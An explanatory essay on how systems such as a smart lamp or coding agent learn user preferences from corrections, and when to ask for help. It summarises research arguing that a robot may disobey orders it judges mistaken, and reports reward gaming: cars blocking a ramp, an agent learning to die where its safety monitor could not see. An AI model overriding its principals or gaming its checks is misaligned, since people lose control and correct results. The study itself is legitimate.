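Step 4 favours small, local repairs. One penalty applies when the program changes the designer's reward for a pair of runs that it already ranks as the person does. Where the ranking is wrong, the program could either raise the score of the better run or lower that of the worse one. A second penalty favours lowering, because faulty reward functions tend to score too highly some behaviour that the designer didn't foresee. Both penalties shrink as the repair proceeds, in case this reasoning doesn't apply.

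The paper proves that a single preference is enough in a favourable case, which the lamp can illustrate. Suppose the designer's guess for films ranks 80% first and 40% second, the person likes 40% best and 20% next, and the reference policy always sets 20%. The program compares 80% with 20%, the person picks 20%, and the score of 80% falls. 40% now has the highest score, although the program has never tested it. A method that tried levels at random would need more comparisons as the number of levels grew. However, one comparison is enough here only because the designer's second choice was right. If the designer had also ranked 100% and 60% above 40%, the program would have needed three.

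Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with faulty reward functions. In one, a reward for high average speed led automated cars to block a motorway's on-ramp, which kept other cars from merging and slowing the traffic. In another, an insulin controller saved money in ways that harmed the patient's health. After two repairs, the method did better than every alternative in three of the tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task.

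Learning from scratch went wrong in the simplest task, in which a robot waters tomatoes on a grid. Runs that reached more tomatoes always won their comparisons, so after 1,800 preferences the program had learned to reward the robot for entering a tomato's square. It gave this reward on every visit, although watering counts only on the first, so the robot went to one tomato and stayed there.

A program, not a person, generated the preferences in these tests from the true reward function. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 preferences, so even two rounds of the smallest size used about 80 times as many as the nine corrections for the lamp. The results support leaving a first guess alone where it works, but they don't show how well nine corrections from a real person would repair it.

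### Borrowing from other users

Other people's lamps can also supply a first guess. Suppose the levels that other owners prefer for films average 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Suppose too that a single correction misses what the person really wants by a standard deviation of 20 points. A new owner's first correction during a film ends at 60%. If the designer weights each source by the inverse of its variance, the estimate is

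(40/15² + 60/20²) / (1/15² + 1/20²) = 47%

The other owners' preferences carry as much weight as 20²/15² = 1.8 corrections, so four corrections to 60% bring the estimate to 54%. If the other owners disagreed more, with a standard deviation of 30 points, their preferences would carry less weight than half a correction, and the first correction alone would bring the estimate to 54%. Other owners' preferences are therefore most useful where people want similar things.

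An average can mislead, though. If half of the owners want 20% and half want 70%, nobody wants 45%. The designer should keep the two groups apart and use the first correction or two to work out which group the new owner belongs to. The designer also needs to know how the other owners arrived at their levels, since many may have kept the default. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that a prior learned from data may be brittle, and their method requires a single reward function partly for that reason.

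### Extending a correction to predicted situations

A correction to a moving system can also apply to situations that have not happened yet. A supervisor who takes the wheel because a car is drifting towards a barrier would object to the same steering half a second later. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* uses these implied objections as extra training data.

Once a second, the program forecasts where the car will be over the next ten time steps if it keeps the same steering and acceleration, and shows the supervisor this path. If the path looks dangerous, the supervisor drives for those ten steps. The program records that the supervisor's action was better than the car's in the current situation and in each of the next L situations on the forecast path. It then trains the policy on these comparisons, and also trains it to copy the supervisor's actions.

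L is the preference horizon. If it is too short, the data leave out dangerous situations that the car would soon reach. If it is too long, the program pairs the supervisor's action with situations that it no longer fits, since the gentle turn that avoids a barrier ten metres away is not enough at two metres. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the learned policy falls short of the person's by an amount of order

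√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε is the training error. δ_pref measures how much the recorded preferences differ from those the person would have in the forecast situations, and it grows with L. δ_dist measures how much the situations in the data differ from those that arise when the policy drives alone, and it shrinks with L. The formula doesn't give the best L, so the researchers tried different values. In a driving simulator, success rose from L = 2 to a peak at L = 4 steps (only 0.4 seconds) and then declined.

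After 10,000 steps of training with a person as supervisor, the policy completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 95% for the person and 46% for the best of eight other methods. The supervisor controlled the car for 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 for the best other method. EIL, which scores uncorrected driving as good enough, completed 1% of its drives. In a further test with a program as supervisor, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% when the policy only copied the supervisor, so the information about what the supervisor rejected was valuable.

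Even the 2,900 steps amount to about 290 one-second interventions, and all the driving was simulated. But the idea of a horizon also applies to the lamp. When the person dims the light at the start of a film, the correction should probably apply until the film ends, but it should not apply at half past ten, when the person picks up a book.

### Inferring preferences from edits

People who use a language model to write often correct the text before they send it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for learning from these edits, called PRELUDE, and an early method, called CIPHER. CIPHER leaves the model unchanged and keeps a list of past tasks, each with a short description of what the user seemed to want, such as "bullet points".

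1. The program finds the most similar past tasks and retrieves their descriptions.
2. The language model merges these into one description, which the program adds to the prompt.
3. The model writes the text, and the user edits it.
4. If the user changed almost nothing, the program stores the description it had just used. Otherwise it asks the model what preference would explain the edits, and stores the answer.

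The first half of step 4 treats a lack of edits as approval. Gao and colleagues could not simply prompt the model to explain why the user made no edits, because it would have inferred that the user had no preferences.

CIPHER was tested on 200 documents to summarise and 200 sets of notes to turn into emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. GPT-4 had a different hidden preference for each type of source, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful stories for news articles, and the agent was never told the source type. In both tasks, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the other methods, measured by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

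The simulated user corrected text much more reliably than the lamp's owner corrects the lamp. GPT-4 first checked whether the text met the preference and edited it only if it did not, because when the researchers asked it to edit directly, it always changed something. The simulated user never skips an edit to save effort, so an unedited text is good evidence of approval. A busy person might send an email in the wrong tone without editing it, and CIPHER would then store the wrong description as confirmed. The test also gave CIPHER 40 or 50 documents for each hidden preference, whereas the lamp has nine corrections across all of its owner's preferences.

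### Keeping spoken corrections as rules

A user who complains in words may state the rule outright, as in "clean temporary files before finishing". Zhou and colleagues found that storing such a rule is often not enough to make an agent obey it. Their system, TellOnce, turns complaints to coding agents into lasting rules. They used two months of one user's sessions to build 19 tasks with 29 preferences to check, and gave six models those preferences in different forms.

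| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and explicit checks | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. TellOnce therefore goes beyond memory.

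1. It looks for a complaint that should affect later tasks.
2. It extracts the behaviour the user wants, where and when this applies, and any exceptions, and backs each rule with the user's own words.
3. It compares the result with the existing rules and revises, replaces or adds one.
4. It writes a check for the rule if it can, and tests the check on three to nine examples that a second call to a language model has labelled independently.
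5. In later tasks it selects the rules that apply, checks the agent's work against them and asks for up to three revisions.

The main test used three simulated users with different preferences. Each corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks, and the researchers then froze the rules and gave the agent new tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, a set of workplace tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 39.2% of its answers with TellOnce, 81.5% with the best rival memory system and 100% with no memory. The gap was smaller in travel planning, with 12.6% for TellOnce and 15.6% for the best rival. TellOnce had the lowest violation rate for all three models on both sets of tasks, and the models completed them about as well as before.

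Zhou and colleagues also checked their simulation against 790 moments in the working histories of five AI researchers. The simulated user complained at 95% of the moments when the researcher had complained and stayed silent at 94% of the others, but its complaint matched the researcher's actual preference only 67% of the time. The simulation is therefore better at predicting when these people object than what they object to, and the content of the objection matters more for a system that learns rules.

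### A direction in the model's activations

Some preferences are hard to put into a rule. A user may keep asking for missing steps in an argument without ever saying that they like detailed derivations. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, skip the description and work with the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes while it writes. In each past session, their program records the average activations during the model's first answer and again during an answer that followed the user's feedback. It subtracts the first from the second and averages the differences over the user's S sessions:

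v = (1/S) · sum of (activations after feedback − activations before)

When the user asks something new, the program adds a small multiple of v to the activations at one layer of the model. It doesn't retrain the model or put the old conversations into the prompt.

The method relies on averaging changes across sessions. The change within one session mostly reflects the session's topic or a factual mistake that the user pointed out. If these parts vary independently between sessions, averaging over S sessions shrinks them by a factor of √S, while a change that the user requests every time remains. With the 60 sessions per user in the study, the unwanted part shrinks by a factor of 7.7, and with nine sessions it would shrink by a factor of three.

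Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. For each user, a language model with access to the profile played the user in the 60 conversations. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then read the profile and judged answers on ten new topics without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers converted these judgements into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The best version raised the average rating from 1364 to 1605 for one model and from 1342 to 1592 for a larger one. Gaps of this size correspond to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. The direction of v mattered, since subtracting it instead of adding it gave much worse answers.

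In a check on five users, a user's own direction also outperformed other users' directions, but only by 32 to 105 points. The gain over the unadjusted model was about 240 points. The ratings come from separate comparisons, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from something most of the simulated users wanted. If so, other users' histories could have supplied much of that benefit.

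The simulation also represents real people less well than the one for TellOnce. The profiles describe careers but not how someone likes questions answered, so the language models had to make up the preferences they expressed and judged. The researchers report no comparison with real users. They point out that a single direction can't represent conditional preferences, such as wanting short emails but long technical explanations.

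### When the system lacks the relevant feature

All of these methods can go wrong when a correction concerns something the system doesn't represent. Suppose the person fits a new bulb, dislikes its cold colour and turns the lamp down. The controller has no feature for colour, so its best available explanation is that the person likes dim light on weekday evenings. It will then dim the lamp even after the person has replaced the bulb. Keeping track of uncertainty does not prevent this, because the controller only compares the explanations it can represent with one another.

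*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds on *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* and tests whether any set of feature weights explains the person's behaviour well. The robot infers the rationality coefficient β, which designers normally fix in advance, together with the weights. If some set of weights makes the behaviour look sensible, the robot infers a high β for those weights. If the behaviour looks random under every set, β is low for all of them, which suggests that a feature is missing. For this to work, the weights must have a fixed overall size, since doubling them all and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

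The full calculation is too slow for a robot that must react to a push, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the person's push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimated β = m / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here m is the number of joints and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose a robot has seven joints, its model includes only the cup's height, and λ = 1. If someone wants the cup lower and pushes almost straight down, with ‖u‖² = 10 and ‖u*‖² = 9, the estimate is 3.5. If someone wants the cup upright, they twist it, again with ‖u‖² = 10, and also lower it slightly. A much gentler push, with ‖u*‖² = 3, would have lowered it as far, so the estimate is 0.5.

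From recordings of people whose goals they knew, the researchers worked out how likely each value of β is when the robot does or doesn't have the relevant feature. This gives a probability p that the known features explain the push, and the update becomes roughly

new θ = old θ + α · p · [Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)]

With p = 1 this is the original rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

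Twelve people tried both versions on a real robot arm. The new version kept the arm's motion significantly closer to the intended one when the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. The two versions performed equally well when the robot had that feature.

The test fails when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, it correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop. When guided along one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Such coincidences are more likely when the robot has a longer list of features.

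A dimmer makes the problem harder. A robot arm can move in many ways, so a push can look like an odd way to lower a cup, but a lamp's level only goes up or down, and some preference for brightness will explain any single correction perfectly. The designer therefore has to look for corrections that conflict. Suppose the person changes the light on five film evenings that look identical to the controller, three times from 80% to 40% and twice from 40% to 80%. With the earlier figures, someone who prefers 40% chooses it 88% of the time, so the probability of this sequence is 0.88³ × 0.12² = 0.01. For someone who chose at random, it would be 0.5⁵ = 0.03. The corrections are about three times as likely under random choice as under a preference for 40%, and 24 times as likely as under a preference for 80%. That is a reason to look for something the sensors miss, such as whether the person is eating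 during the film. But at nine corrections in two months, it may take a year to collect five in the same circumstances.

### Choosing between a narrow and a broad rule

Most of these methods have a setting that determines how far they generalise a correction. This setting is the horizon L in Predictive Preference Learning, the number of similar tasks the method uses in CIPHER, and the scope of each rule in TellOnce. UPSHIFT has no such setting because it adjusts every answer in the same direction.

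Suppose the person dims the lamp to 40% during a film on a Tuesday evening. The designer could apply that setting to films on weekday evenings, to all films, or to everything on weekday evenings. All three rules fit the correction equally well, so it cannot help the designer choose between them. Five more corrections during films on weekday evenings would make it less likely that the first was an exception, but they would not distinguish the rules either. Only a different combination of activity and day can do that, such as a film on a Saturday or a book on a Wednesday evening.

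Until then the designer has to rely on prior beliefs, for example 25% for the first rule, 60% for the second and 15% for the third. The probability that 40% is right for a film on Saturday is then 60%, and for reading on Wednesday it is 15%. It makes sense to extend the change to a new situation if

probability that it is right > harm if wrong / (harm if wrong + gain if right)

If the gain and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the designer should dim the lamp on Saturday but not for reading. If the harm is three times the gain, the threshold is 75%, and the lamp should stay at 80% for Saturday's film for now. A high threshold suits a coding agent that has learned to delete temporary files, because a rule that is too broad could destroy work in another project, while one that is too narrow only means the user has to remind the agent.

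If the designer leaves Saturday at 80% and the person dims the lamp then too, the case for the broader rule becomes much stronger. With the earlier rates of 80% for a person with the standing wish and 20% for one without it, the probability that the rule covers all films rises from 60% to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

which passes even the higher threshold.

People who correct a system in words can remove much of this guesswork by adding "this time" or "from now on". Zhou and colleagues used 192 instructions to test how well TellOnce picks up such differences. The system stored none of the 48 that concerned only the current task, and none of the 24 that left it unclear when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 lasting ones, and two automated judges agreed that it had captured the behaviour, scope and trigger correctly in 105. A dimmer provides none of this information,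 but a remote control with one button for "just now" and another for "from now on" would give the lamp's designer most of it, though users would have to press one more button.

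## Deciding how fast to rely less on manual input

As corrections accumulate, the lamp's controller should need less help. The designer then has to decide how often the controller should ask the person for input, and how much an unrequested correction should count when it conflicts with what the controller has learned. These decisions are easy to confuse but separate, since a controller that never asks for input can still follow every manual change to the dimmer.

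### Obeying a correction or following the learned model

Suppose a lamp controller estimates from past films a 95% probability that the person likes 40% brightness while watching. Tonight the person turns the lamp up to 80%. The controller could leave it there, or treat the change as a mistake and return to 40% after ten minutes.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this choice in a simple repeated game. In each round a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The robot's aim is to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows the weights in the reward function, and the person sometimes gives a poor order, as in the noisy-rational model. A blindly obedient robot always follows the order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far,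 including the latest one, and takes the action that scores highest under its estimate. Milli and colleagues compare the two by

autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's action − expected reward of the ordered action

Suppose a robot infers a person's preferences from their orders and chooses actions using the average of all possible reward weights, each counted by its probability given those orders. Its expected reward is provably never lower than that of a robot that always obeys. The reward is linear in the weights, so the action that scores best under the average weights also has the highest expected reward, and the ordered action is one of the candidates. The two robots do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise the inferring robot gains by disregarding some orders, and in the long run it follows only the optimal ones. It can gain more when people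 make more mistakes, but their orders are also noisier evidence, so the gain takes longer to appear.

With the earlier figures (a gap of 2 points and β = 1), someone who likes 80% is 7.4 times as likely to turn the lamp up as someone who likes 40%. Tonight's correction therefore reduces the odds in favour of 40% from 19 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. That is still a probability of 72%, so a lamp that infers preferences would turn itself back down.

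The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose that on 10% of film evenings the person wants 80% for a reason the sensors don't detect, such as eating dinner in front of the screen. The probability that 40% is right tonight is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% before the correction and 44% after it, so the lamp should stay at 80%. If the designer leaves these dinners out of the model, the lamp will override the correction, and more than half of those overrides will be wrong.

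Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. Robots that lacked relevant features followed too few orders, and some would have done better to always obey. Robots with extra, irrelevant features followed more orders than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. This is a reason to give a system too many features rather than too few. But with only nine corrections to learn from, the list of features needs to be short. A designer who keeps it short should let corrections stand more often to compensate.

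The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If the robot has the right features, the actions should nearly always match, because some set of weights makes almost any sensible order the best choice. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and didn't hurt performance otherwise. The test wouldn't help the lamp, though, because any single turn of the dimmer fits some preference for brightness.

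The lamp's designer can avoid most of the problem by separating tonight's brightness from the long-term estimate of the person's preferences. A correction can set the brightness until the film ends while changing that estimate only a little. Obeying a correction for the occasion is a sensible default when a mistaken one would do little harm. Milli and colleagues give a counterexample in which a child accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual.

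### Handing over on a schedule

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes methods by whether the algorithm asks an expert for the right action, the robot requests help, or the person takes over, as in HG-DAgger. A designer who uses either of the first two kinds needs a rule for asking less often.

The simplest method is to fix a schedule in advance. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) do this for DAgger, the training method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In round i, the expert controls a share p^(i−1) of the steps and the learner controls the rest. With p = 0.5, the expert's share is 100% in the first round, 50% in the second and 25% in the third, and it averages 20% over ten rounds. The theory requires only that this average tend to zero as the number of rounds grows. Ross and colleagues often got the best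 results from the most abrupt schedule, in which the expert has control only in the first round.

There is good reason to hand control to the learner early, because it has to make its own mistakes before the expert can show it what to do next. A learner trained only on the expert's own driving can make up to T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps, where ε is its error rate in the situations the expert reached. With T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, that is ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors.

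The schedule reduces the expert's control, but the expert still has to label every situation the learner visits. After a few weeks, the lamp's owner would no longer touch the dimmer but would still have to note down the preferred level ten times a day. The schedule is also the same no matter how good the learner is.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) makes the number of questions depend on what the learner has yet to find out. The program imitates a person, called the demonstrator, in a world that never restarts, so it cannot practise first and act later.

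1. The program starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior probability.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. It ranks the models and keeps the plausible ones. A model stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it.
4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, and it takes the action with that probability.
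5. The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree. With the probability left over, the program asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the lamp's controller has two plausible models for films. Under model A, the person chooses 40% brightness nine times in ten and 80% otherwise. Under model B, they choose 40% six times in ten and 80% otherwise. The lowest probability under either model is 0.6 for 40% and 0.1 for 80%. These add up to 0.7, so the controller asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the two models start out equally probable, α = 0.01 and A is true, it takes roughly 20 answers to eliminate B. The controller then has one model left and stops asking.

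Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking tends to zero. If q is this probability at a given step, w is the prior probability of the true model and A is the number of actions, then

expected sum of q³ over all steps ≤ A · (24/w + 12) / α³

The right-hand side is finite, so q cannot stay above any fixed level. If it stayed at 10%, every step would add 0.001 and the sum would eventually pass any limit. The proof begins with a simpler problem in which the learner sees every action. There, models that predict badly lose probability, so a model that keeps at least a share α must come to predict about as well as the true one. The expected sum, over all steps, of the squared disagreement among the plausible models is therefore finite. This disagreement is q, which accounts for two of the three factors in q³. The third arises because the imitator sees the demonstrator act only when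 it asks, which happens with probability q.

A small α makes the program unlikely to discard the true model, which stays on the list forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in 1,000, then α = 0.00001 makes that probability at least 99%. However, for a lamp with six levels, these values put the limit on the sum at about 10²⁰. The theorem guarantees that frequent questions end at some point, but the lamp could still ask the person about roughly a tenth of its decisions for longer than the age of the universe.

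In a toy example, they ended much sooner. A program recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. The program started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs, it asked the human agent for an average of 487 of roughly 12,300 recommendations, or 4%, and no client left.

All this assumes that one of the models on the list is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. If no model includes the dinners, the lamp's controller may settle on one in which the person, when watching films, chooses 40% brightness 70% of the time and 80% brightness the rest. Once the remaining models all made the same predictions, the controller would stop asking and pick between the two levels at random in those proportions. A change in the person's taste would cause a similar failure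 unless the list already included a model of someone whose tastes change in that way. The remaining models can therefore still be wrong when the controller stops asking.

Practical systems often measure disagreement among several neural networks, as Kelly and colleagues did for HG-DAgger. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show that a fixed threshold on this measure triggered no request for help in a driving simulator before the car in front turned suddenly, but triggered one on a curve the learner could already handle. They instead train a function to output +1 where the learner's action differs from the expert's and −1 where it matches. The car asks for help when the output is high, so requests decline without a preset schedule as the learner's actions come to match the expert's. They report a 40% improvement in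 both the expert's workload and learning efficiency over ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help in unfamiliar or risky situations. But the function needs recent expert actions for comparison, and a system that rarely asks for help collects few of them.

### Asking when failures rise

A designer can also let the system work alone until its results get worse. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) does this with CLIPR, which first asks the user a few questions and has a language model turn the answers into written rules. CLIPR then makes decisions in batches and records the share of each batch that the user accepts. If the latest share is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average so far, the language model assesses whether the rules are at fault and whether to ask the user about them. CLIPR adopts a revised rule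 only if it does at least as well as the old one on the decisions made since the last revision.

Thirty people tried CLIPR on kitchen tasks. On tasks like those it had asked about, CLIPR made the preferred choice 84% of the time, compared with 61% for CIPHER, the method that learns from every edit. Participants also found that CLIPR took less effort. In separate tests with simulated users, it made up to 96% fewer language model calls than CIPHER.

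Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are stable and that the user accepts or rejects every decision. Few lamp owners would respond to every decision. If the controller instead counted silence as acceptance, the trigger would never fire for someone who had given up on making corrections.

The trigger is also slow to react to gradual change, because a steady decline lowers the average and increases the standard deviation. Suppose the accepted share starts at 90% and falls by two points with each batch. Apart from an automatic check on the first batch, the trigger would not fire before the eighth, at 76%. If the share fell by four points per batch, it would take just as many batches. Comparing each batch with a fixed standard, such as the best early results, would avoid this delay.

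### Asking at random

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed keeping a human in what he calls the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system would need a person's judgement, it consults the person with a small fixed probability, say 0.001%, regardless of its own signs of trouble. The person may answer long after the decision. When it doesn't consult the person, the system predicts what they would have answered and acts on the prediction.

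Christiano gives two reasons for never reducing the probability of manual input to zero. The first is to keep people in practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. This requires little input per machine, because one person could look after thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day. The second is that the system needs examples of the person's judgements to predict them. A system that has a good model of people may need very few examples, and similar systems can share them.

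For a single lamp, a 0.001% probability of asking is far too low. At ten decisions a day, the lamp would ask one question every 27 years. Ten thousand lamps would together ask one question a day, but the answers would come from different people, who like different levels. At a probability of 2%, each owner would get a question about every five days.

Asking about randomly chosen decisions, rather than those the controller is least sure about, guards against differences between the training data and actual use. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that such differences, for instance a coincidence that holds only in the training data, can make a system perform badly in use even if it did well in training. Random sampling removes the difference if any decision may be sampled and the system cannot predict which ones will be. The sampled decisions are then typical of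 all of them, so a system that does well on a large sample must also do well on the rest, apart from sampling error. Continued sampling also keeps the data up to date. According to the article, less demanding measures will probably be enough for most systems.

A controller that asks only when its models disagree would never ask about the dinners, because its models agree about films. If it instead asked about a random 2% of its decisions, and made one film decision a day, it would ask about a film every 50 days on average. That is slow, so it makes sense to use both methods. The designer should keep the two sets of answers separate, because only the random ones give a fair estimate of how often the lamp is wrong.

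Asking the person about randomly chosen decisions measures how often the system makes errors but prevents few of them. If the system asks about 2% of its decisions, the other 98% go ahead unchecked, which is acceptable for a lamp but not for a surgical robot.

### When an error cannot be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study decisions where a single mistake may be irreparable. An agent can either act or ask a mentor, and it tries to maximise the chance of getting through all its decisions without a catastrophe. They first show that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, and an answer in one reveals nothing about another. An agent that asks too rarely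 enters most regions without an answer and has to guess, and the small risks accumulate. With a 1% risk of disaster at each of 500 guesses, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.7%.

The agent can safely ask for help less and less often under two further assumptions. The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known class that ordinary methods can learn, and an action that the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. The algorithm asks at random times to learn how the mentor decides. It also asks before taking an action that the mentor has not chosen in any sufficiently similar situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) likewise has the agent act alone only in familiar states.

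The number of questions falls very slowly, at least as far as the proof guarantees. For T decisions in situations described by n features, the limit on the share of decisions that need a question is proportional, apart from logarithms, to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

With three features, such as time, day and activity, the exponent is −1/14. Halving the limit then takes 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) times as many decisions. A real system may do much better than this worst case, but a designer who wants the guarantee should expect to keep a person available for a long time.

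### What supervision has cost

An early experiment shows how much human time this can take. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a program learn Atari games and block every action that would lead to what they had defined as a catastrophe. After about four hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking and the person left for good. In two of three games, the network then prevented every catastrophe. The researchers estimate the person's time as

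time per decision × decisions watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In the game Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per decision and saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 decisions, so collecting the 120 examples needed took about four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 decisions. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

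These figures are out of date, since they come from programs that learned each game from scratch over millions of frames. But the formula still applies. As a system improves, someone has to watch it for longer to see it fail, so an hour of supervision yields the most examples of failure at the start.

The third game, Road Runner, shows the risk of ending human supervision permanently. The first version of the blocking network worked well for 16 million frames. Then the program learned to score more points by dying at the top of the screen, where the network failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised program. The person had watched only the early play, which contained no examples of this behaviour.

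### How much error-free evidence is enough

If somebody inspects n decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate may well be above zero, and its upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/n when n is greater than 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) discusses this situation for surgeons who report operations without complications.

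The rule follows from the chance of finding no errors in n decisions. If each decision independently has a probability p of being wrong, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np) when p is small. It equals 5% when np is about 3, so an error rate above 3/n would give a more than 95% chance of at least one error.

To show that the lamp is wrong in at most 0.1% of cases, the person must inspect 3,000 decisions and find no errors. At ten decisions a day, this takes 300 days. If the person corrects only one bad decision in five, the same test requires 15,000 decisions without a correction, which takes about four years. The table also gives the time needed for less strict limits.

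| Upper limit on the error rate | Decisions to inspect | If the person inspects them all | If the person corrects one bad decision in five | With one random question every five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 days | 15 days | 5 months |
| 1% | 300 | 30 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 days | 4 years | 41 years |

A single error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so meeting the 0.1% target would take about 4,700 inspected decisions. The limit also applies only to the kind of decision in the sample. Thirty good decisions on three consecutive weekdays are no evidence about films at the weekend. As with silences, decisions that share a cause should together count as one.

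By the same arithmetic, a person could have caught the failure in Road Runner quickly. With the faulty network, the program died about once in 500 frames on average. A random sample of 1,500 frames would have contained at least one death about 95% of the time, and a person could have looked through the sample in 20 minutes at 0.8 seconds per frame.

### When old evidence expires

The calculation so far gives a decision the person approved four years ago the same weight as one approved yesterday. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) measured how often preferences change around events in people's lives. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described new experiences they had planned and rated six preferences that each experience might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least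 three points on a seven-point scale. Participants chose preferences they thought might change, so an ordinary preference probably changes less often in an ordinary two weeks.

Most preferences seem to last. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 sustained interests in records of what people engaged with online. People kept returning to 77% of these interests, while 13% faded. Engagement is an imperfect measure of preference, but the figures suggest that a designer who regularly discards all old evidence would lose a lot of evidence that is still valid.

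Systems tend to rely on outdated preferences for too long. Li and colleagues gave 25 language models six months of simulated conversation in which a user mentioned a life event but did not say which preferences it had changed. When the models answered wrongly, all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, although the researchers had selected the questions to be hard. Adding one sentence that stated the change improved the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. Asking one question soon after a life event may therefore help a system more than months of old records.

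Forgetting selectively also helps. Someone who moves the sofa may want a different light for films but the same light for reading. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) present a method for choosing among language models' responses. It keeps a separate measure of uncertainty for each direction in the space of features. Each observation reduces uncertainty, but if a prediction misses by more than the user's recent average error, the program increases uncertainty in the direction of the miss and explores more there. They tested the method on ratings from 1,500 users, with simulated changes in some of their preferences. The method did 3 to 10 points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate, and about as well as a method without exploration when preferences were stable. They also prove that no fixed rate of exploration does well both when preferences are stable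 and when they change.

But their program receives a score for every response it selects, while the lamp receives a correction about once a week. With so little feedback, the controller could mistake a single exception for a change of preference and discard something it had learned correctly. Waiting for a second correction of the same kind, or for an answer to a question, would be safer.

Change also affects how much an unrequested correction should count. Suppose a preference has a 5% chance of changing each month, as it would if a relevant event occurred every three or four months and 17.5% of such events changed it. After a year without new evidence, the chance that it is still the same is 0.95¹² = 54%. If it has changed, let the two levels be equally likely. The controller's 95% confidence in 40% for films should then have fallen to

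0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 74%

If the person now turns the lamp up to 80%, the probability that they prefer 40% falls to 28%. When that probability was still 95%, the same correction lowered it only to 72%. A controller that doesn't discount old evidence will therefore respond too little to corrections that show the person's preference has changed.

Old evidence also loses value for the 3/n rule. At 5% a month, the chance that a preference lasts through the 300 days of inspection is about 60%, and the chance that it lasts through four years is about 8%. If the person checks r decisions a month and each month a share d of the old answers stops being relevant, the number of answers that still count approaches

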